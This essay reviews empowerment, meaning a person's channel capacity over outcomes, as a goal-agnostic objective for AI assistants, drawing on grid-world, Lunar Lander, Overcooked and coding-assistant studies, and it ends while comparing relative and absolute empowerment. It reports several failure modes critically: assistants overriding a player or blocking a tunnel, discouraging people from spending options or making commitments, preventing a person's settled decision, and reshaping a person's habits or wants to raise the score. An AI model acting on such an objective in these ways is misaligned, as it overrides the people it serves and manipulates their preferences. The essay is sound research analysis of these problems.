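# Empowering others as an objective for AI: relative and absolute empowerment, untrustworthy recipients and trap-like options

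## What it means for an AI to pursue other people's power

Some AI researchers propose that a machine built to help people should increase what they are able to do and let them decide how to use that ability, without first working out what they want. In the more common approach, the system works out what someone wants and then helps bring it about.

A household robot has no information about what a resident wants as she stands in the hallway of her flat. It can unlock a door, drag a heavy box out of the corridor, or block the kitchen doorway. The first two actions leave her able to do more and the last leaves her able to do less, which is clear without knowing her goals. An objective built on this observation is goal-agnostic, meaning that it makes no assumption about which goals she has. She is its recipient, the person whose power the AI tries to increase.

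Designers looked for an objective that doesn't depend on guessing people's goals because such guesses go wrong in several ways. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people make choices that are bad by their own standards, do not always know their goals, and change their minds. A system that optimises a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a small version of this problem by placing a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for her to move and giving her an assistant that could move them. When the assistant inferred her goal from her movements, it sometimes put a block on the square she was heading for. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the two stayed stuck until the trial timed out. Inference still worked best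 when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one. The argument for a goal-agnostic objective therefore rests on the assistant's ignorance of the person's goals, and it weakens as the assistant comes to know the person better.

There is also a reason to empower people even when the AI knows what they want. Suppose the robot knows that the resident wants to reach the end of a blocked corridor. It could clear the corridor or carry her there. Du and colleagues use this case to distinguish helping someone act from acting for her. Myers and colleagues compare the assistant they have in mind to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome.

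### Empowerment in bits

A machine needs a numerical measure of "able to do more" before it can pursue that goal. The standard measure comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which draws on information theory, the field Claude Shannon developed to study communication channels. The paper treats the world as a channel, with an agent's actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output. The channel carries a lot of information when different actions reliably lead to different results. It carries none when all the agent's actions lead to the same result, which means the agent has no control.

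Mutual information is the amount that someone who sees only the outcome learns, on average, about which action the agent took. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In symbols, I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where A is the action, S′ is the outcome (the later state), H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

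This number depends on how the agent happens to choose. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, however free it is to do otherwise. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to capture what an agent could do, so they took the largest value over all the ways of choosing, which information theorists call the channel capacity:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here E(s) is the agent's empowerment in the present state s, A is a sequence of actions, and p(a) ranges over every probability distribution from which the agent might draw that sequence.

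Back in the hallway, suppose the resident can reliably end up in any of four places: the hall, the bedroom, the bathroom or the kitchen. If she picks each with equal probability, her final position gives 2 bits of information about her choice, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions. No other way of picking gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot unlocks a door that leads to four further rooms, she has eight outcomes and 3 bits. In general, k reliably reachable outcomes give log₂ k bits, so each doubling of the outcomes adds one bit. If the robot instead blocks the kitchen doorway, it reduces her outcomes from four to three, or about 1.58 bits. If it confines her to the hall, she has one outcome and zero bits.

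The word "reliably" matters in that rule. If her only choice is between staying put and trying a sticky door that opens half the time, she has two possible outcomes but only about 0.32 bits of empowerment, because an observer who finds her still in the hall cannot tell whether she tried the door. She reaches that maximum by trying the door 40% of the time. An even split gives slightly less, which is why the definition takes the maximum over distributions of her actions. Options that are unusable or redundant add nothing. In a toy case from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors but gains by opening only two, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads somewhere she can already go.

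The designer partly decides what counts as a different outcome. The 2005 definition used the agent's own sensors, so an agent could score highly just by standing in front of a mirror, as the AI writer Jacob Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Many later authors measure influence on the state of the world instead, but someone still has to choose which parts of the state to include. A second paper from the Hertfordshire group, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), shows how much this choice matters. On an open grid, its agent could reach 61 cells in five steps, worth 5.93 bits. Near a box it could push, the agent's empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the box counted as a further outcome. When the agent could no longer sense the box, the figure went back to 5.93 everywhere, even though the box could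 still be pushed.

### How far ahead, and under whose choices

Those five steps are the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the measure counts an agent's influence. No theory determines how long it should be. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze at several horizons. At one step, the values ran from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in an open spot, and reflected only how many walls stood next to each cell. At ten steps, they ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the high values were roughly at the cells from which the rest of the maze was quickest to reach. Once the horizon is long enough for the agent to walk anywhere, every cell has the same value, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

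How far ahead an assistant looks can determine whether it helps or gets in the way. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep another agent's choices open without knowing that agent's reward. With a long enough horizon, the assistant opened a door and stepped aside so the other agent could walk down a tunnel to a prize. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel's entrance. A narrow tunnel offers few options over the next few steps, so keeping the other agent out seemed to preserve its choices.

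The other choice in the definition is to take the maximum. Channel capacity scores a state by the most influence a person's actions could have from it, but people do not choose their everyday actions to maximize that influence. Myers and colleagues therefore use effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have under the way she is predicted to behave. They calculate the mutual information between her current action and a future state, given how she and the assistant actually act, and add this up over time with later moments counting for less. They do this partly because a learning system only has samples of how people do behave, not data on a hypothetical person who behaves optimally.

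The two measures can differ widely. If the resident with four places to go heads for the kitchen 97% of the time and splits the rest evenly, her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her choice carries only about 0.24 bits of information. The second measure seems sensible in giving little weight to rooms she rarely enters, but it also gives a low score to someone who knows exactly what she wants and goes straight for it, because her actions vary very little. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that maximising this kind of information takes randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to remove. Averaging the prediction over many goals the person might have eases the problem, but the measure then depends on goals again.

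### Influence over what?

Cannell raises a problem for measuring empowerment by channel capacity. Some fairly short string of characters would give anyone who typed it billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out which string it is. On a naive reading, channel capacity doesn't account for that difficulty, so everyone counts as able to get the money. A person's real power depends on what she can figure out and carry through as well as on what she can physically do.

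Capacity also doesn't depend on whether anyone could care about the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues recognised this from the start and did not treat it as a defect. They imagined a creature in total darkness that can emit a flash and see it, and remarked that empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, useful or not. That may be fine for a theory of how sense organs evolve, but it is a problem for an assistant, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built an example to show how serious it can be. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one robot policy, she can't reach any of the goals, but she has a board of seven switches that nobody has any use for. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the board is frozen and she can attain any of the four goals with certainty.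 That gives only 13 distinguishable histories (four goals, each reached at one of three moments, plus reaching none), or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity therefore chooses the first policy, even though it puts all her goals out of reach.

The alternative is to define power as the ability to attain many possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a wide list of things a person might want. For each one, their robot estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she wanted it, giving less weight to later success. The estimate uses a model of how people behave given a goal, which can include limited foresight, mistakes, and what she expects others to do. The robot never forms a belief about which goal is hers, so the objective stays goal-agnostic. If she can attain any one of k goals with certainty, her power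 is log₂ k bits, the same as under the previous measure. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain, people are fallible, or the world contains many switches.

It is much less clear how often capacity and goal attainment diverge in practice. The switchboard is a contrived example, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. There, ranking the states by capacity and ranking them by a score that rises with goal attainment gave fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. They warn that this set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was also somebody's possible goal and there were no useless switches. Real homes and computers contain many things that a person could change but would never want to, so the random environments probably make capacity look like a better guide to goal attainment than it is.

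To measure goal attainment, someone must list the possible goals and supply a model of human behaviour, and the result is only as good as both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising attainment can exploit the choice of list. Channel capacity requires neither a list of goals nor a model of human behaviour, which is much of the reason people used it first.

### From bacteria to advanced AI

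Empowerment began as an idea about an agent's own interests. Klyubin and colleagues asked what a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank might have in common, and answered that each has more it could do next. The theory treats an agent with zero empowerment as dead. The researchers' advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) makes the same point with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

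*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applied empowerment to someone other than the agent itself. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself. Salge and Polani doubted that any robot could interpret a word like "harm", and proposed three channels to replace the three laws. The robot maintains its own empowerment, which stands in for self-protection, and the human's, which stands in for safety. It also keeps open the channel from the human's actions to its own sensors, so that she can still direct it. In one simulation, a laser harmless to the robot blocked a person's way. Her empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let her pass, and low when the robot crowded her. Salge and Polani offered these ideas as heuristics for a robot that already had a main job, not as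 a full account of ethical behaviour.

In a 2022 essay on an online forum, Cannell went further, proposing other people's empowerment as the main objective for advanced AI instead of a detailed model of human values. Heitzig and Potham are now working on a version for whole populations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not call any of the measures they compare a safe objective by itself.

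A formula written for one agent and its surroundings leaves several questions open when it has to guide a powerful system among many people. One is what to compare a person's power with. The resident has 2 bits whether the robot has 3 or 30, and whether her neighbour has gained or lost power. Another is whose power should count, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that even the mathematics for a single agent does not carry over directly to several who interact. A third is which options are worth having. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, which gains the option of jumping but never takes it if it looks after its own empowerment. A robot that leads someone else to the edge adds the same option to her score, but she decides whether to jump.

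## How an AI is trained to raise one person's empowerment, and whether that person gains

When only one person is involved, most of those questions can wait. The first two to answer are how a machine can estimate her power well enough to act on it, and whether she is better off when it does. Researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Here the reward is an estimate of the person's power. Outside very simple environments, nobody can calculate that power exactly, because they would have to consider every sequence of actions open to her. The methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

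### Random tries and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues estimated power by simulation. Starting from the present situation, their program plays out many random sequences of actions and looks at where they end. Widely different endings mean that the person can do a lot from there. On a small grid they ran 1,000 sequences and took the logarithm of the number of distinct endings, which comes close to the log₂ k rule for k reliably reachable outcomes. They then added the estimate to whatever other reward the assistant had:

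$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot E_{\text{human}}$$

R_original covers duties unrelated to the person's goal, such as not bumping into things. E_human is the estimate of her power, and c is a weight the designer chooses.

In the harder version of the grid with heavy blocks, the simulated person started at the centre with a block on each side. Over 100 trials with random goals, the empowering assistant ignored her goal, yet she always reached it, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that chose between two candidate goals got her there in an average of 2.57 steps when the right goal was on its list. When the list was wrong, she reached her goal in only 55% of trials, and when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, she reached it in 50%.

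Counting endings doesn't work when positions are continuous, because no two random sequences end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues therefore used variance instead, which measures how widely the endings scatter. Variance is quick to compute but only loosely related to choice. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor has a variance of 25. Someone who can stop at any of eleven points along it, a metre apart, has a variance of 10, despite having far more options (3.46 bits against 1). Variance also rises when the endings scatter by chance, so the method relies on the amount of randomness being roughly the same everywhere. On the grid it still gave success rates of 99% and 100% in the two layouts, though the routes were longer.

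They used this quick version to help people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's commands and could override them. It could not see the flags and had only a memory of the last 20 commands. With simulated pilots, the empowerment bonus helped substantially when the pilot pressed a wrong button 30% of the time (landings rose from 8.5% to 30.7%), but it did not help when the pilot kept repeating its last command (38.4% and 37.3%). Then twenty people played 50 games with a copilot trained on the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. They also rated their control of the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.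 Their comments suggested that the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control over the sideways thrusters.

The players did gain, since they were trying to land and did so about twice as often. It is less clear that they gained because their own power increased. The copilot also earned reward for landing, so the bonus only supplemented a known task. And the bonus depended only on where the craft could go next, whoever was steering, so the copilot lost none of it by taking the controls away from the player.

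### Counting the places someone can reach

Du's method needs a simulator to play out the random sequences, and it requires knowing which actions the person can take. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader, and they score the leader's situation in one of three ways. "Discrete choice" is the number of different states the leader could be in after a fixed number of steps. "Entropic choice" is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the leader will be, given how it usually behaves. "Immediate choice" is how unpredictable the leader's next move is.

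Entropic choice is the practical measure for large worlds because an observer can estimate it from a record of what happened. It differs from empowerment only in that it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the leader's actions are known. That uncertainty is zero in a world without chance, so the difference matters only when outcomes are partly random. Entropic choice can then count randomness as freedom. If a faulty lift takes a passenger to one of four floors at random, whichever button she presses, she has 2 bits of entropic choice and no empowerment.

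The assistant moves around in the same world as the leader, so it could also raise the variety of future states just by varying its own behaviour. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how uncertain the future is once the assistant's own actions are known, so that only variety from other sources counts.

In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a door separated the leader from an apple, and the door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. Nobody told the assistant about the apple. They report that, across three kinds of environment, assistants trained on the choice score performed about as well as ones trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. One environment was a game of tag, in which the assistants had to keep the leader from being caught. Cannell suggests that they outperformed the directly trained assistants there because the choice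 score gave them feedback at every moment, while the reward came less often.

The same experiments produced the short-sighted assistant that blocked the tunnel, and counting the cells the leader can reach shows why. On an open grid, a leader that moves one cell at a time can be in any of 25 cells after up to three steps. At the closed end of a tunnel one cell wide, it can be in only four. An assistant that looks three steps ahead therefore scores the leader higher when it keeps the leader out of the tunnel. If the assistant looks far enough ahead for the leader to walk in and come out again, the tunnel only adds cells the leader can reach, so the assistant has no reason to block it. The horizon that makes the assistant helpful depends on the length of the tunnel. A designer can measure that on a grid, but has no obvious way to find the equivalent number for a person's career or a week's work.

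### Learning influence from experience

Random simulation and counting both fail when the world contains many objects. To estimate the person's effective empowerment, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead used contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from false ones.

The assistant first records stretches of activity in which it and the person both act. For each moment it picks a later moment from the same stretch, usually a near one and now and then a distant one. One network turns the earlier situation, together with the person's action, into a list of numbers. Another does the same without being given her action, and a third encodes the later situation. Training makes the numbers for each moment match those for what really followed it, and drives apart the numbers for moments that don't belong together. Eventually the closeness of the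 match shows how much more likely a later situation is after this particular beginning than it is in general. Subtracting the match found without her action from the match found with it leaves the part that is due to her:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Here s is the present situation, s⁺ the later one and a_H the person's action. If the resident of the flat goes to each of four rooms equally often, an observer gives the kitchen a probability of one in four. If seeing her turn left makes the kitchen certain, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. If seeing her turn left doesn't change the probability, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The average of this logarithm over many moments is the mutual information in effective empowerment. The assistant receives the logarithm as a reward, gathers more experience, improves the estimate and repeats the cycle.

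Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this score and what the person gets. They model her as someone who picks better actions more often than worse ones, with a number β for how reliably she does so. In slightly simplified notation, the result is

$$J \ \geq\ \frac{e}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where J is her average reward, 𝓔 her effective empowerment and e the constant 2.718. More empowerment guarantees a higher floor under her reward. The proof requires that the assistant look far enough ahead, that she could in time reach any state of the world, and that the goals she might have be spread evenly over all those states. J is an average over all of those possible goals. A particular woman with a particular goal may do worse while the average improves, and a rising floor doesn't show that the average itself has risen.

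On the block grid, the new method matched Du's with two blocks, though it learned more slowly, and did much better with larger numbers of blocks, where Du's method fell below an assistant that moved at random. A harder test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant had to work from images. The "human" was a program trained by imitation. The scores in three kitchens were:

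| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferring the reward | Random simulation | Assistant acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The right-hand column, which shows an assistant pressing buttons at random, is the baseline to compare with. In the cramped room, the contrastive method scored almost eighteen times as much as Du's, but only about a third more than the random assistant. In the other kitchens, it beat the random assistant by 21% and 40%. It did learn to cooperate recognisably. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it waited for the player to drop an onion into an empty pot and then added one of its own, following the player's lead even though another pot was nearly full and finishing that one might have been quicker.

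Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people. The assistant also had to observe every action taken by the person it was helping, which is easy in a game but often impossible elsewhere.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from the earlier grids and games to language models. It addresses a problem many programmers would recognise. The assistant offers a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then spends her time fixing the one assumption the assistant got wrong. The proposed solution is for the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where a real decision begins.

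The training procedure cuts finished programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how probable the code after each cut was, given only the code before it. It keeps the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. Suppose the next four tokens (words or fragments of words) had probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. Multiplying these together gives total probabilities of 99% for the first token, 94% for the first two, 85% for the first three and 42% for all four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

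The connection with empowerment runs through an inequality. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the eventual program can't exceed the uncertainty about that token:

$$I(\text{next token};\ \text{future text}) \ \leq\ H(\text{next token})$$

If what she will type next is obvious, typing it gives her hardly any influence, and she loses little by letting the assistant type it. But text that is hard to predict can also give her little influence, so the method can't be used to confirm that she has much influence where the assistant stops. The wording of a comment, for example, is hard to predict and makes almost no difference to the program, yet the assistant stops there just as it would before a choice of algorithm.

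Ellis and colleagues trained three small open models on 4,138 competitive programming questions. Another language model, Gemma, stood in for the human and wrote one program per question, and failed attempts were kept in the training data. In the main test, Gemma also played the programmer on 554 new problems, adding up to ten tokens at a time and accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions. With the trained assistant based on Meta's Llama, 17.6% of the problems were solved, compared with 7.0% when the same model was trained to always continue for 20 tokens and 6.4% without this training. When a larger Llama model played the programmer, the Llama-based assistant scored 28.2% and the best alternative 17.0%. For one of the other two trained assistants, the scores were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference about the size of the statistical error.

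The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. The paper's tables show averages of about 98% and 117% over the 20-token version, depending on which model plays the programmer, and only one of the six pairings comes near 192%. That is still a large effect, but the set-up probably contributed to it. Unlike a real programmer, the simulated one could not change code once it was in the file, which harshly penalized assistants that wrote too much. The tables also include no score for the programmer working alone, so they show that this assistant was better than other assistants, but not that it was better than having no assistant.

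Eighteen people then tested the trained assistant against an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen of the eighteen said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.6 per suggestion against 12.9). The difference in how relevant the suggestions were was too small to favor either assistant. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the untrained one made 333 that were nearly twice as long.

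People preferred the assistant that interrupted them less and said less at a time. It is harder to tell whether it stopped at the right places, because people might also have liked an assistant that was merely quieter. The threshold had also changed, from a total probability of about 80% in the simulations to about 6%, after participants in a pilot favoured the looser setting. Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not how many problems they solved. The study is at best suggestive evidence that people gained power over their work.

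### Power as a stand-in for unknown goals

All these methods assume that power helps a person whatever her goals are, and Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* defends that assumption in full. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to need the same things along the way. One person may want to write an opera and another to cure a disease, but both do better if they are alive, healthy, well informed and rich. Researchers usually discuss this as a danger, because it suggests that an AI with almost any goal will try to gain power. Cannell instead argues that if nearly every long-term plan requires power, an AI can advance someone's plans by increasing her power, without knowing what the plans are.

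He states the claim using a discount factor β, the weight given to each moment relative to the one before it. As β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the best plan for maximising power and the best plan for maximising what the person really values converge. He presents this as a consequence of existing theorems and does not prove it himself. He also argues, on practical grounds, that people's values change, so an AI that has learned a slightly wrong model of them becomes more wrong every year, whereas power stays useful as values change.

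Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a result by Turner and others about an agent choosing between two actions. If the futures available after the first action include a copy of all those available after the second, plus others, then the first action is the better choice under most possible goals. An assistant that doesn't know the goal should therefore choose the first action.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how far such results extend. The paper is about AI agents that seek power for themselves, but its reasoning applies to anyone who chooses the option that best serves her goals. Tarsney represents a situation as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that she could bring about from it, and draws her goals at random without favouring any outcome. She is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything another does and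 something extra, and almost certain to choose it if it extends her reach in every direction. More money or energy can come close to doing that. Learning a fact for free can also add to her options without removing any, because she can ignore the fact and act as she would have anyway. The robot in the hallway does the same for her when it unlocks a door and closes none.

Most real choices close off some options, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every pair of situations and still predict what people with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In one situation, a person can rule out any single outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other nine. In the other, she can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, and the other nine share the rest equally. Someone who dreads one outcome and is content with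 all the others should want the power to rule it out, because the second situation leaves an 8% chance of it. Someone who cares about only one outcome should want the power to promote it, because that raises its chance from 11% to 25%. Tarsney calls these people "easy to please" and "hard to please", and which situation gives more power depends on which kind of person is choosing.

Channel capacity ranks the two situations without taking the person's goals into account. The power to rule out an outcome measures 0.152 bits, and the power to promote one measures 0.133 bits. An assistant that maximises channel capacity would therefore give everybody the power to rule out an outcome, which would cut the hard-to-please person's chances of getting an outcome she likes by more than half. The two situations can't be compared without some knowledge of her goals, even though both are measured in bits.

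This weakens Cannell's argument without refuting it. Tarsney assumes we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, but we know more than that about people's. A few facts about what people usually fear and hope for would settle many of the cases he leaves open. But an assistant that used such facts would no longer be goal-agnostic, and could make some of the errors the approach was meant to avoid. Tarsney also makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which would attract people with almost any goal. Cannell has in mind AI far more capable than humans, so he may be arguing about the situations where convergence is strongest, which are also those where one person's gain could harm other people most.

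The theorems also differ from the proposal in how they treat options. In Tarsney's framework, a situation is worth as much as the best thing the agent can do from it, and options matter because she is going to use one. An AI that maximises empowerment is instead scored at every moment on the options a person has, so its score falls whenever she uses one up. Several of the objections to Cannell's essay are versions of this problem.

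### Options that nobody may spend

In the Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues tried weights for the empowerment bonus between 0.00001 and 10, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can go in many directions while it is in mid-air but not once it has landed, so a copilot rewarded mostly for keeping options open can score higher by never landing.

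A commenter on Cannell's essay took this as proof that human empowerment is not a safe thing to maximise. Cannell replied that almost any machine-learning system fails under some settings, and that the game is too short to be a fair test. He argued that if the lander had limited fuel and a crew whose mission continued for years after touchdown, landing safely would keep the most options open. He is probably right about that lander, but his reply adds facts that make landing useful for something later, and a player may simply want to land. Du and colleagues also found the right weight by counting successful landings, rather than deriving it from the theory of empowerment. They could do this because they knew what the player was trying to achieve.

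Money raises the same difficulty over a longer period. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that an AI devoted to making him powerful would ignore what he wanted the power for, and would discourage him from using it because that might use it up. It would help him save money but never spend it. Cannell accepts much of this, but answers that a lot of apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when somebody pays for an evening with friends and strengthens her friendships. For spending that doesn't, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, he would either make the AI discount the future as much as the person does or have it learn her short-term wants directly. These exceptions are why his title includes the word "almost".

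This is a larger concession than it looks, because an AI that learns her short-term wants is doing the inference that empowerment was supposed to replace. It also has to decide where the short term ends. The commenter who raised the hovering copilot noted that the AI is short-sighted if the cut-off is too early, hoards if it is too late, and behaves oddly near any fixed date. Cannell's best defence is that short-term wants are much easier to learn than long-term values, so the AI would be guessing only where guesses are fairly safe. That seems plausible for meals, but less so for the big decisions that people make in order to bind themselves.

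The objection from commitment is that people sometimes give up options on purpose, and an assistant that kept those options open would thwart them. For example, a protester has herself tied to a tree, or a tourist boards a submarine that she can't leave for hours. Myers and colleagues name this as perhaps the main risk of their own method. They observe that a couple with a new baby can travel to far fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

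Cannell's general answer is that such choices often bring power of another kind, as the submarine trip gives someone a story worth telling. Having a child might fit that pattern too, if one looks far enough ahead. But this answer makes having a child right only when it leads to more options later, and people don't usually have children for that reason. A commenter called JenniferRM raised the extreme case of someone who decides to end her life after living for centuries. Cannell agrees that his AI would try to prevent her, and counts this in its favour because he thinks nearly everyone in that position would rather be rid of the suffering than die. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia. If a person's settled decision can be a reason to help her give up options, an objective that counts only options can't take that reason into account.

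### Changing the person

An AI could also raise a person's power by changing what she wants instead of changing her surroundings. One of Cannell's critics compared two plans. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to her on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday making her want power more, and from Tuesday onwards she gathers more resources herself. The critic could not see how the formula would score the first plan higher. Steiner argued that an AI that kept nudging people towards power, as in the second plan, might leave them all wanting the same thing, whatever they valued to begin with.

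Cannell has two replies. An AI that surpasses people could earn the resources more efficiently by itself, so it would gain little by remaking her. It also has to identify her in the future to calculate her future power, so she must remain recognisably the same person. Steiner objected that this makes identity a constraint for the AI to satisfy, and that a powerful optimiser will change everything the constraint doesn't protect. Cannell insists that the AI would have no reason to alter her long-term goals. He accepts that it might have a reason to make her more patient, and that it would eventually seek to change some aspects of people's minds, in what he considers their long-term interest.

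The strength of the incentive depends on which measure the designer chooses, and this favours Cannell more in theory than in practice. Channel capacity takes the maximum over everything the person could choose, so changing her wishes but not her abilities leaves the score in her current state unchanged. The AI would gain only indirectly, if she became less inclined to use up her options. Effective empowerment depends on how she is likely to behave. If the robot could unsettle the resident who nearly always heads for the kitchen until she visited all four rooms equally often, it would raise her score from about 0.24 bits to 2 without opening any new doors or serving her goals any better. Entropic choice has the same feature. These are the measures that a machine can learn from experience, and they reward an assistant as readily for changing a person's habits as for removing obstacles. The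 Overcooked experiments could not have revealed any such problem, because the player was a program with fixed habits.

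## Relative and absolute empowerment: power compared with what

If an AI's actions affect only one person, empowering her means giving her more power than she had before. When its actions also affect someone else, and the AI has power of its own, the designer has to decide whether the measure of her power should depend on how much power the other person and the AI have.

Write E_U for the power of the user, who is the AI's recipient. E_B is the power of a bystander, someone the AI affects but isn't trying to empower, and E_A is the AI's own power. Absolute empowerment counts the user's power alone, and the two relative forms subtract somebody else's:

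$$\text{absolute: } E_U \qquad \text{relative to the AI: } E_U - E_A \qquad \text{relative to other people: } E_U - E_B$$

Because bits are logarithms, a difference in bits is a ratio of options. If outcomes are certain, a user with 4 bits can choose among 16 of them and an AI with 6 bits among 64. The difference of −2 bits means that she has a quarter as many options as the AI. A designer could also use her share of everyone's options:

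$$\text{share}_U = \frac{2^{E_U}}{2^{E_U} + 2^{E_B} + 2^{E_A}}$$

The three shares always sum to one, so nobody's share can rise unless someone else's falls. The three powers themselves can all rise together.

A designer can also compare someone's power with a baseline, which is the power that person would have had if the AI had behaved differently. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a baseline to measure what bystanders lose when an assistant helps someone else. Subtracting the same baseline from every available action's score doesn't change which action scores highest. A baseline changes the AI's choice only when the designer uses it as a limit, for example by forbidding any action that leaves the bystander below it.

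"Absolute" and "relative" empowerment are descriptive labels, not established terms. Most work on empowering others maximises one person's power, or a total, without naming that choice. Research on games has older terms for the same contrast, applied to payoffs instead of power. The forum essay *Should EA's be Superrational cooperators?* lists some of these terms: an "altruistic" player maximises the other player's payoff, a "cooperational" player maximises the sum, and a "competitive" player maximises the difference. In these terms, an AI that maximises E_U is altruistic towards the user, while one that maximises E_U − E_B competes on her behalf.

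### Four actions, scored three ways

Suppose the user and the bystander start with 4 bits each and the AI with 6. The AI can do one of four things. It can teach the user a skill, or block the bystander's access to something he relies on. It can do research that helps both people somewhat but that mostly only the AI can use. Or it can switch itself off, in which case both people lose its help. The numbers are invented:

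| Action | User | Bystander | AI | User minus bystander | Human average minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Teach the user | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Block the bystander | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | −3.5 |
| Do the research | 7 | 7 | 12 | 0 | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Absolute empowerment is highest for the research, which takes the user from 16 options to 128. The user's power minus the bystander's is highest for blocking, although the user gains nothing from it. The human average minus the AI's power is highest for switching off, which halves both people's options. The user's share of all options is also highest for switching off, at 47%, compared with 44% for teaching and 3% for the research.

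Teaching is the most ordinary kind of help on the list, but it ranks first under none of these scores. It ranks first if the designer maximises the user's power without letting the AI's power grow. That constraint rules out the research, and teaching leaves the user with more power than either of the other two actions.

A designer could try to get the same result by subtracting only a fraction of the AI's power. If the score is E_U − λE_A, teaching scores highest when λ is between one-sixth and one-half. Below that range the AI does the research, and above it the AI switches itself off. If the score uses the average of the two people's power instead of the user's, teaching never scores highest, because the best option changes directly from research to switching off at λ = one-third. A real designer would have no table showing where such thresholds lie. Minimising the gap between user and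 AI, which would count as "equalitarian" in the terms of the essay on effective altruists, also picks teaching here, since both end up with 6 bits. But a world in which both had no power would get the same perfect score.

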